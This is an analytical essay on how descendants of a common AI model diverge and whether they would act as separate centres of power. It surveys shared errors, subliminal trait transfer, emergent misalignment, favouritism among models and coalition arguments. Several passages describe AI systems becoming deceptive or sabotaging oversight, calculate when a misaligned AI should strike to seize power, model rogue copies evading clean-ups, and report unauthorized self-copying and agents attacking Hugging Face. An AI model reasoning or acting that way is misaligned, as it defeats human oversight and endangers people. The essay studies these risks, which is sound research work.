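The same could be true of the developers who still build on Llama and Gemma, or they may just be slow to change. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, notes that there is little empirical research into why users adopt open models. Researchers could test the two explanations by offering Llama's remaining developers a newer model of the same size, with their adapters and tests already converted. Those who still chose Llama would probably have a niche that the newer model doesn't serve.

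## How different models with a common ancestor become

Family trees show which models are related. Laufer and colleagues' evidence that sibling models resemble each other comes from developers' descriptions, so researchers have to test the models themselves to find out how different two descendants are. The answer depends on what kind of difference they test for.

The coding and legal models in the earlier examples do different tasks, but they may share errors. If their common base misreads dates written with the day first, the coding model might put a wrong deadline into a program and the legal model might put one into a contract. They may also share goals, in the loose sense of what a model tends to promote when a request leaves room for choice.

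Differences in tasks, errors and goals matter for different reasons. Types need different tasks to coexist. They need different errors for one to catch the other's mistakes or keep working when the other fails. Different goals affect whether the models would act as separate centres of power, although rival owners can also use identical models against each other. The three can vary separately. For example, if a law firm fine-tuned its copy of the legal model to recommend the firm's own services, the copy would have a new goal but the same task and largely the same errors.

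### Shared mistakes

Errors are the easiest of the three to compare, because public leaderboards record many models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. It measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices.

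Common descent probably explains some of this agreement. A Llama 3.2 model that handles images chose the same wrong answer as a related text-only Llama model 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement between two models, and a shared architecture added 7.6. Neither figure measures the effect of inheriting weights. Models from one developer often share training data and methods as well as ancestors, and two companies can train the same architecture, or network design, from scratch on different text.

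More accurate models also agree more often when both are wrong. By the same estimates, two models that are both two standard deviations more accurate than average agree on about 15 percentage points more of their joint errors than two average models do. That is as much as a shared developer and a shared architecture add combined.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

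κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. Two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers, so that one company's successive models wouldn't distort the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Some of the models compared may still have shared an ancestor, because developers sometimes build on one another's open models, but comparing across developers makes shared ancestry unlikely to explain the whole trend. Two types built from unrelated bases could therefore also make similar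 mistakes.

To isolate the ancestor's effect, researchers could fine-tune two base models separately on each of two datasets, producing four descendants. They could then check whether pairs with the same base share more errors than pairs with the same fine-tuning data.

Shared errors can make separate owners behave alike. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the quarter of applicants their model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews. Shared errors explain only part of the difference, because some firms drew the same model and some applicants were poorly suited to the job.

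### How traits pass between siblings

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. This suggests that developers who distil one model into another may find it difficult to copy only a single skill.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, this student often names cats more frequently than it did before fine-tuning.

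As a control, Cloud and colleagues paired teachers with students built on a different base model, and the trait didn't transfer. If the numbers had contained an ordinary hint about cats, a capable model from any family should have been able to pick it up.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why ancestry could matter. Its preference for cats is a, the number it writes is a + b, and both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. The teacher's training raises a to 1, so the teacher writes 1. The student trains only on that number. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises both to 0.5. The student now writes 1, and its preference for cats has risen to 0.5.

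In a student with a different ancestor, the same weights may do different things. If the number that student writes is b − a, learning to write 1 lowers a to −0.5, and its preference for cats falls.

The general argument works in the same way. Let δ be the small change in weights that turned the ancestor into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. A student that starts from the ancestor's weights and learns to match the teacher's outputs takes a first step proportional to

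JᵀJδ

The component of this step along δ is proportional to |Jδ|², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, or at worst not away from them. This holds only when the steps are small and both models start from the same weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how closely related teacher and student have to be. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, and varied the random initial weights and the training data, changing only the order of the data for Pythia but the text itself for OLMo. Each cell in the table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, followed by the median gain among those students in percentage points.

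| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished base model | 97%, +35.3 | 86%, +9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47%, +6.0 | 37%, +2.1 |
| Training data only | 16%, +1.9 | 48%, +3.4 |
| Neither | 19%, +0.8 | 37%, +2.5 |

In both model families, siblings from the same finished base were by far the most susceptible to the trait. But the trait also passed between models that shared neither starting weights nor data, so a common ancestor helps but isn't necessary. In OLMo, sharing starting weights alone made no difference.

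Ancestry mattered even less when Tang and colleagues used a richer form of distillation, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. Sibling models had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Developers increasingly use this method, so the experiments with numbers may overstate the importance of ancestry.

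Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the prompt and on the size of the adapter they trained, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when there was no instruction. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so adapters aren't always needed.

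*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the weaker transfer between families. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns nearly the same shift. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students hardly acquired the trait. Different families represent a trait by different directions, so a shift that explains one model's numbers may not help predict another's.

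Subliminal learning can keep sibling models alike only if one trains on the other's output. In that case, filtering the data may not be enough to keep out the sibling's other traits. The evidence so far mostly concerns animal preferences, which are very different from the goals that would matter in a contest for power.

### How narrow training can change a model broadly

Descendants can also diverge much faster than their tasks would suggest. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

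Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote 6,000 questions on each subject and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models became broadly misaligned when trained on either kind of wrong answer, but not when trained on the correct ones. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

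*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two models fine-tuned from the same base to give financial advice could therefore behave very differently outside that job.

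The controls are just as important for an AI lineage, because most developers try to train on correct answers. Specializing a model in sound legal or medical advice didn't change its values by this measure. But data that are only partly wrong can still cause misalignment, which appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong in health and three-quarters in code. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

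Even a badly misaligned descendant keeps much of its ancestor's internal structure. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity in GPT-4o that seem to represent kinds of character and that the model probably learned from its original training text. The most influential, which they call a "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned descendant they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the descendants less misaligned.

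Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the ancestor's internal activity on a question could be used to predict how aligned the descendant's answer would be. Similarly, in the Llama experiment, the researchers took the direction that represented honesty in the original model and strengthened it in the misaligned one, which cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. An attacker who had learned to manipulate one descendant might therefore be able to manipulate its siblings, even if they had different goals.

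### How easily the change reverses

Wang and colleagues used fewer than 150 examples of secure code to realign a model they had trained on insecure code. The same amount of correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But some wider forms of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after further training, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

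In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on alternating sets of bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign it, and further bad advice then had little effect. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

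Recovery also depends on what caused the problem. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares two kinds of corrective training on a larger Qwen model. Training the model to recognize its own text reduced misalignment from all three harmful datasets. The other kind reduced it for two but had no effect on misalignment from the third, which contained bad medical advice. The researchers think corrective training works only if it restores an ability that the harmful training damaged.

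How long a descendant's goals stay different depends mainly on who can retrain it. It could keep unusual goals for years if its owner wanted it to, or lose them at the next update.

### Whether models favour their relatives

If sibling models cooperated more readily with each other than with outsiders, they might act as a bloc even while doing different jobs. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 9 to 25 AI agents from up to five open model families. In one game the agents had to elect a leader, and in another they voted one another out. The rules did not reward agents for siding with their own family.

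The researchers scored how closely the factions followed family lines, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.76 when agents could see everyone's family name, and from 0.02 to 0.08 when they saw no names. In the decisive test, the researchers shuffled the names, so that a Qwen model might appear as a Gemma model. The factions then followed the false names, with scores from 0.18 to 0.69.

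The agents were therefore responding to labels, and showed no sign of recognizing their real relatives. Models with a common ancestor might not form a bloc if they are sold under different brands, while unrelated models might form one if they share a brand. The factions also lowered the groups' success rate in games that required agreement, from 96% without labels to 81% with them.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured how often 12 open models gave up their own answer after seven other participants all gave the same wrong one. The models switched 13.3% of the time when the others had no labels and 6.9% when the labels said they were GPT models. When the labels named the model's own family, the rate was 16.4%, which may differ from the unlabeled rate only by chance. A meaningless division into blue and green groups lowered conformity to the other group even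 further, to 4.2%. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

Some models rate themselves highly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that 73 of 80 responses from GPT-4o favoured it over Anthropic's Claude, and only five favoured Claude. But a model's preference for itself does not necessarily extend to a model with the same ancestor but a different name and job.

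Shared errors can produce favouritism without any labels. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A company that used one descendant to choose its next model, or to check another's work, could therefore favour that descendant's lineage without intending to.

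### Which differences researchers have measured in real families

Researchers have measured shared errors in hundreds of publicly released models, but they have not separated the effect of a common base from that of common data. The evidence that models in real families differ in task comes mainly from what developers say their models are for. The experiments on goals used models that researchers had altered in the laboratory, and measured the models' answers to test questions rather than their behaviour over months of work. Del Giudice and colleagues did observe behaviour, but in copies of one model rather than in descendants that different owners had fine-tuned.

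The laboratory results suggest that siblings trained on good data for different jobs would keep similar goals, as Evan Hubinger's argument from homogeneity assumes. An owner who wanted different goals could probably instill them with a few thousand examples. Making the siblings err differently would be harder. Goel and colleagues call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without reducing its abilities, and their results suggest that starting from a different base model would not be enough.

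## Whether coexisting descendants would be separate centres of power

Training a model on good data for a new job seems to leave its goals mostly unchanged, although an owner could probably give it different goals cheaply. Some writers on AI expect the descendants of one model to act together because they are so alike, while others expect them to serve rival owners or turn on one another.

### Would similar models act together?

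In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first highly advanced AI system would have few real competitors, because most organisations would use or fine-tune copies of it instead of paying to train a rival. A government that didn't want to depend on a foreign model would probably copy the first developer's method, because a failed training run would be very expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build its successors, which would tend to share its faults.

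Hubinger expects that either nearly all of the resulting systems would be aligned, meaning that their goals match what their developers intended, or nearly all would be misaligned. He also expects them to coordinate easily, since they would have similar structures and perhaps almost the same weights. One lineage could then do coding and another legal work for years, and the two could still act as a single centre of power.

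Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, replied that claims of similarity should always specify how the systems are alike. He expected developers to use similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and thought alignment would depend heavily on the data. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly changes which abilities it uses and doesn't change its goals. The later experiments on emergent misalignment partly support both views, since training on correct data left a model's values unchanged but training on wrong answers changed them.

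Shah also objects that human beings are very similar, yet they fight wars and fail to reach agreements. Even identical systems can conflict if their preferences are indexical, meaning that what they favour depends on who holds them. Suppose a buyer and a seller each use an unaltered copy of one model to negotiate the price of a machine. The buyer would pay up to £100,000, and the seller would accept as little as £60,000. Each copy is told to get the best price for its client. The copies may reach a deal quickly because each can predict how the other reasons, but they still have to divide the £40,000 between those limits, and a larger share for one client leaves less for the other.

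Hubinger accepts that AI systems would have such preferences if they served people who have them. He thinks bargaining among people with aligned AI systems would be much less risky than bargaining with a misaligned system. Even if he is right, those people would still be separate centres of power.

The case for easy coordination is stronger for misaligned systems that share a goal for the world as a whole, because no copy would care which of them carried it out. Hubinger thinks faulty training would produce much the same wrong goal each time, but Shah doesn't see why it would.

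Military history also suggests that enemies can use similar designs. In the Second World War, the British Spitfire and the German Messerschmitt 109 were both metal monoplanes with a single powerful engine. Rival air forces tend to build similar aircraft because they need to do the same things. Rival AI powers would all need models for engineering, persuasion and computer security, so each might run its own full set of types. If two hostile states each ran the same ten types, the centres of power would be the two states, not the ten types.

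### When each new version is a rival

A more alarming argument treats even successive versions of one program as enemies. It assumes that advanced AI systems pursue a fixed goal without limit. Suppose version alpha's goal is to fill the universe with blue paperclips, and its developers then change the colour to red in version beta. If beta succeeds, alpha's goal fails completely, so even a small edit makes the two versions rivals. Alpha also has reason to act quickly, because its developers are about to replace it with a program that has fewer bugs and more training data.

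How long alpha should wait before trying to seize power depends on two growth rates. Let P be its chance of overcoming humanity, and let N be the number of AI systems that would then fight over the result, each with an equal chance of winning. Alpha's overall chance of success is P/N. Suppose P starts at 1% and N at 1. If P doubles every year while N grows by half, P reaches 100% after about 6.6 years. By then there are about fifteen systems, so waiting has raised alpha's overall chance from 1% to about 7%. If P grows by half every year while N doubles, the overall chance falls by a quarter each year. Alpha then does best to attack immediately, although its chance of success is only 1%.

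Two such systems might try to build strength together. Suppose each has a 50% chance of final victory if both wait. If only one strikes early, it has a 51% chance and the other has 10%. If both strike, each has 20%. Each system does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 20% instead of 50%.

They could avoid this by agreeing on a compromise, such as a universe with red and blue paperclips in proportion to each system's strength. Each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might manage this better than human governments do, but nobody has shown this. Two systems that permanently adopted a joint goal would become one centre of power.

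This argument and Hubinger's lead to opposite predictions. If systems have different goals and risk being replaced, we should see many weak, failed attempts to seize power. If they share a goal, a system loses less by being replaced and can wait until all of them are ready to act together, so early attempts should be rarer. How often such attempts occur before any successful takeover could therefore help show which view is closer to the truth.

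The weakest part of the argument about versions is its assumption that they would have different ultimate goals. Developers mostly change what a model can do, and fine-tuning it for a new job need not change its ultimate goal. Even if the assumption were correct, the usual result would be a war with one survivor, not a lasting return to multipolarity. Several powers would last only if the others always joined forces against whichever system came closest to winning.

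### Coalitions against the leader

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared this kind of alliance to the evolutionary advantage of being rare. He said that when one species becomes very successful, all the others gain from evolving ways to counter it. He described this as coalition politics in the limit of very large numbers.

Millidge thinks a world with many AI powers is more likely than a world with one. A single system could pull far ahead of the rest only if each improvement made the next at least as easy, and he thinks most returns in the real world diminish. Effort spent on one ability also can't be spent on others, which encourages specialization. His example is plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without any one kind displacing all the others.

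Training time also limits how far a leader can get ahead. Suppose training a successor takes four months and the nearest rival is five months behind. The leader can complete only one round of improvement before the rival reaches the leader's present level. To turn its advantage into permanent control, the leader would need to improve much faster or start with a much longer lead.

A leader may also be too weak to defeat all its rivals combined. If it holds 40% of the world's computing power and three rivals hold 20% each, it can beat any one of them but not all three together. Millidge points out that there is "a big gap" between being more powerful than any single rival and being more powerful than all of them combined.

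These arguments are about how several powers might avoid becoming one. They apply less well when one lineage has already won, because a coalition needs members with resources of their own. If independent owners of the winner's descendants held 10% of the computing power, even together they would face an opponent with 90%. Coalitions could preserve separate centres of power after a split, but something else would first have to create the independent owners.

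Each kind of plankton keeps a share of the ocean, but none can overrule or bargain with another. Many types of AI model could similarly coexist under a single owner, so the diversity of plankton does not show that power would be divided.

Millidge also describes ways the number of AI powers could fall without war. If AI agents could merge, they might pursue a joint aim instead of trading. They could also exchange parts of their weights, much as bacteria pass genes to unrelated neighbours. A useful change could then spread from one lineage to another and make them more alike, as interbreeding did to the whitefish. This would directly threaten the separation between types, but it would reduce the number of powers only if the owners also gave up their separate aims or resources.

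### A winner that keeps its copies in line

A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it, has a single power at the top. That power could be a world government, a dictator or an AI system, provided it could prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton could still allow much variety at lower levels. For example, it might permit thousands of specialized descendants and intervene only when one gathered enough resources to challenge it.

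A winning AI developer could keep its weights secret, refuse to serve customers who were building competitors, or buy any descendant that became too successful. Bacteria have no such options, and strain L in Lenski's flasks couldn't stop strain S from eating the acetate that L released. The developer could also redesign the environment in which descendants compete. Bostrom saw a singleton as a possible means of controlling evolution because it could change which variants prosper.

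Carl Shulman suggested in 2010 how a group of copies might stay loyal to a common aim. He was writing about whole-brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would reproduce how a human brain works, but much of his reasoning applies to any mind people can copy. Members would care more about the group's aims than about their own survival, so they would accept deletion when it helped the group. The group could also regularly replace them with fresh copies of a saved original it already trusted. Shulman called these groups superorganisms and expected competition to favour them.

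A simple calculation shows why replacement would help. Suppose a copy's goals shift by one unit in a random direction every day. Some of the shifts cancel out, so after n days the typical difference between two copies is

√(2n)

units. After a year it's about 27 units. If the group replaces every copy once a week, the typical difference never exceeds about four. This assumes that the shifts are random. If every copy's work pushes it in the same direction, the copies may drift away from the original without drifting apart.

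Most language models in service today already have fixed weights until their developer trains them again. Their behaviour can still change if they keep notes or receive different instructions, but the developer can delete the notes. When the group replaces copies, it loses whatever they learned unless it trains that knowledge into the next original. A winner that valued specialized experience would therefore have to tolerate some differences between its copies.

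A winner could let its descendants specialize without letting them become independent, but only while it controls all the copies. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, and a foreign government with a stolen copy can give that copy any goals it likes.

### Bred and free-living AI

A descendant might also escape from every owner. In their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues warn that the breeding of AI by humans could turn into their ecosystem scenario, in which nobody controls how AI reproduces.

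*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which was involved in the work, explains the concern by comparing AI development with animal breeding. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't weaken human control over the animals' reproduction. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction would also favour the variants best able to evade it.

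Suppose a million copies of a model are spreading across the internet without permission, and 1,000 of them are good at hiding. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The first clean-up leaves 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 hidden ones. The second leaves about 100 ordinary copies and 250 hidden ones. Defenders have removed more than 99.9% of the copies, but the share that can hide has risen from 0.1% to about 71%.

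The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this danger is much further off. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He also disputes the claim by Müller and his co-authors that open-weight models, which many people use and modify, look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and this was still husbandry. Because the breeders wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog. Boudry argues that many independent AI breeders would similarly make it less likely that every lineage converged on one dangerous type.

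The example of dog breeds supports the hope that an AI lineage would split. But dogs are not centres of power, however many breeds there are, and the same could be true of fine-tuned models. In that case, any new centres of power would be the companies, governments and other groups that owned the models.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Friederich and Boudry (2025) treat the difference between breeding and blind evolution as a matter of degree. The more people with foresight direct the process, the less it resembles natural selection. They agree that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger society.

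The two sides continued the argument in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that such abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also warn that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so a rare but catastrophic fault could go unnoticed.

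Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that current systems have no interests of their own. A moth's deceptive markings help its genes spread, but a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He adds that many AI products combine several models that perform brief tasks and have no lasting identity. If he is right, a descendant today can give its owner power but can't be a centre of power itself.

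Agents that work unsupervised for long periods may fit this description less well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had jointly attacked Hugging Face. The agents came from one developer and were in the same evaluation, so the incident can't show whether descendants modified by different owners would cooperate.

A model that copied itself freely wouldn't necessarily become a political power. Computer viruses use stolen resources and have survived decades of efforts to remove them, but they don't negotiate or pursue a common plan. Boudry expects people to use obedient AI systems to hunt down any that escape. A descendant that could earn money, rent its own servers and defend them would be a more serious competitor than a virus.

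The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want humans to have complete, centralized control over AI reproduction. This could prevent AI systems from becoming independent powers, but whoever held that control would decide which descendants could exist, which could bring the world closer to a singleton. Rana and Singh propose, as a more limited first step, that regulators assess both what a model can do and how evolvable the whole system around it is.

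### What turns a type into a centre of power

A descendant is a separate centre of power, rather than just a separate type, if it meets four conditions. It has its own resources, such as money, data, electricity and chips. It alone decides how many copies of it run. Its goals differ from those of the other powers. And it can resist an attempt to shut it off. A descendant may meet these conditions by itself or, more plausibly for now, together with the person or organisation that runs it.

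| Arrangement | Own resources | Controls its copying | Distinct goals | Can resist shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several derivatives run by one developer | No | No | No | No |
| Fine-tune rented through the developer's interface | Some, but not the computing power | No | Often | No |
| Open-weight model on its owner's machines | Yes | Yes | Often | Mostly |
| Model living free of any owner | Only what it earns or steals | Yes | Possibly | Partly |

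Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, are an example of the first arrangement. They may serve different customers, but Anthropic can alter or withdraw either of them, so together they add at most one centre of power, Anthropic itself.

In the second arrangement, a bank might send examples of its work to a developer, which fine-tunes a model and runs it on the developer's computers. The bank has its own money and aims, and it may be powerful for other reasons. But if the two companies have a dispute, the bank can't take the model with it. The developer can also raise the price, change the safeguards or retire the base model.

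Open weights put a descendant's owner in a much stronger position. If the bank has downloaded the model and has machines to run it on, the original developer can't delete that copy, and the bank can keep running it without the developer's help. The bank could still lose its electricity or its supply of chips, and a government could order it to stop.

An open-weight descendant may still need the ancestor's owner to supply newer base models. If the leading developer stopped publishing its weights and general models kept improving by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, they would be 28 points ahead of the bank's base model after two years. The bank could go on using its model, but it would become less and less able to compete with anyone who had the latest one. A descendant can therefore be safe from being shut off and still lose its independence in practice, unless its owner can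 train new base models or find another supplier.

### Counting types and counting controllers

Ecologists often measure diversity with a formula that gives more weight to common types than to rare ones:

1/Σp²

Here p is each type's share of the total. Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is. Ten types with a tenth each give 1/(10 × 0.1²), or 10.

Now suppose one company controls eight of the ten types, and two other companies control one each. The shares by controller are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the count is

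1/(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1/0.66

or about 1.5. The variety of models hasn't changed, but most of the apparent multipolarity has gone. If the two smaller companies also rent their models from the largest one, a count by who can shut the models off gives exactly 1. In the opposite case, ten equally strong governments that all run the same unaltered model give a count of 1 by type and 10 by controller.

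The results also depend on what the shares measure. If the largest company serves 80% of users but has only half the computing power, and the other two have a quarter each, the count based on computing power is about 2.7. Computing power is probably the better measure in a military contest, while users or revenue may matter more in a commercial one.

A count also doesn't show whether one controller can overrule the rest. A group with one controller at 60% and four at 10% each has a count of 2.5, while a group of three at 40%, 30% and 30% has a count of 2.9. The counts are close, but the 60% controller can outweigh all the others combined, and no controller in the second group can. The largest share is therefore worth reporting alongside the count.

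We can roughly apply the formula to the open models that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives came from Qwen, 11% from Llama and about 10% from Gemma. The formula gives about two if we count by the family that supplied the base model, however the remaining 10% is divided. The number would be far higher if we counted by the developers who made the derivatives. Neither figure measures power, because a derivative that nobody uses counts as much as one that runs a bank.

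Biologists can make only the first kind of count, the number of types, because strains in a flask have no owners. That number rose when a new strain appeared in cultures of S.

### Counterweight or dependant

Cross-feeding can preserve a second type without giving it power over the first. Strain S benefited from the acetate that strain L released, but L didn't need S. An AI specialist that checked the leading model's code could similarly depend on that model without being needed in return. It could influence the model's owner only if the owner would lose something by cutting it off.

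A dispute between OpenAI and Cursor shows how such dependence can work. Cursor makes a program for writing code and offers its customers models from outside developers. It depends on access in the same way as a company that rents a fine-tune, although it isn't a descendant of an OpenAI model. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, so in early October it was too soon to know how much business Cursor would lose, or whether the companies would reach another agreement.

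The announcement came after a change of owner, not a change in Cursor's work. Cursor's niche still existed, but a supplier could decide to stop serving the company in it. Cursor can at least turn to other developers. If one lineage had displaced all its rivals, a company in Cursor's position would have no alternative unless it already held a copy of the weights.

A model's owner and its customers can depend on each other. Suppose the owner earns 2% of its revenue from a customer that needs the model for 60% of its sales. The owner would lose little by ending the relationship, while the customer might not survive. If twenty such customers negotiated together, the owner would risk 40% of its revenue and would have to take them seriously. This is a coalition of the kind Millidge describes, and the owner could try to break it up by offering some customers better terms.

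A specialist would also have more influence if it held something the owner couldn't replace, such as a hospital's patient records or the only trusted system for checking the leading model's work. The owner would then have reason to avoid a dispute, but also to build a replacement. A law requiring the owner to keep supplying its customers could protect them for longer, but they would then depend on the government that enforced it. A permanent licence to the weights would make them more independent if they had their own machines to run the model.
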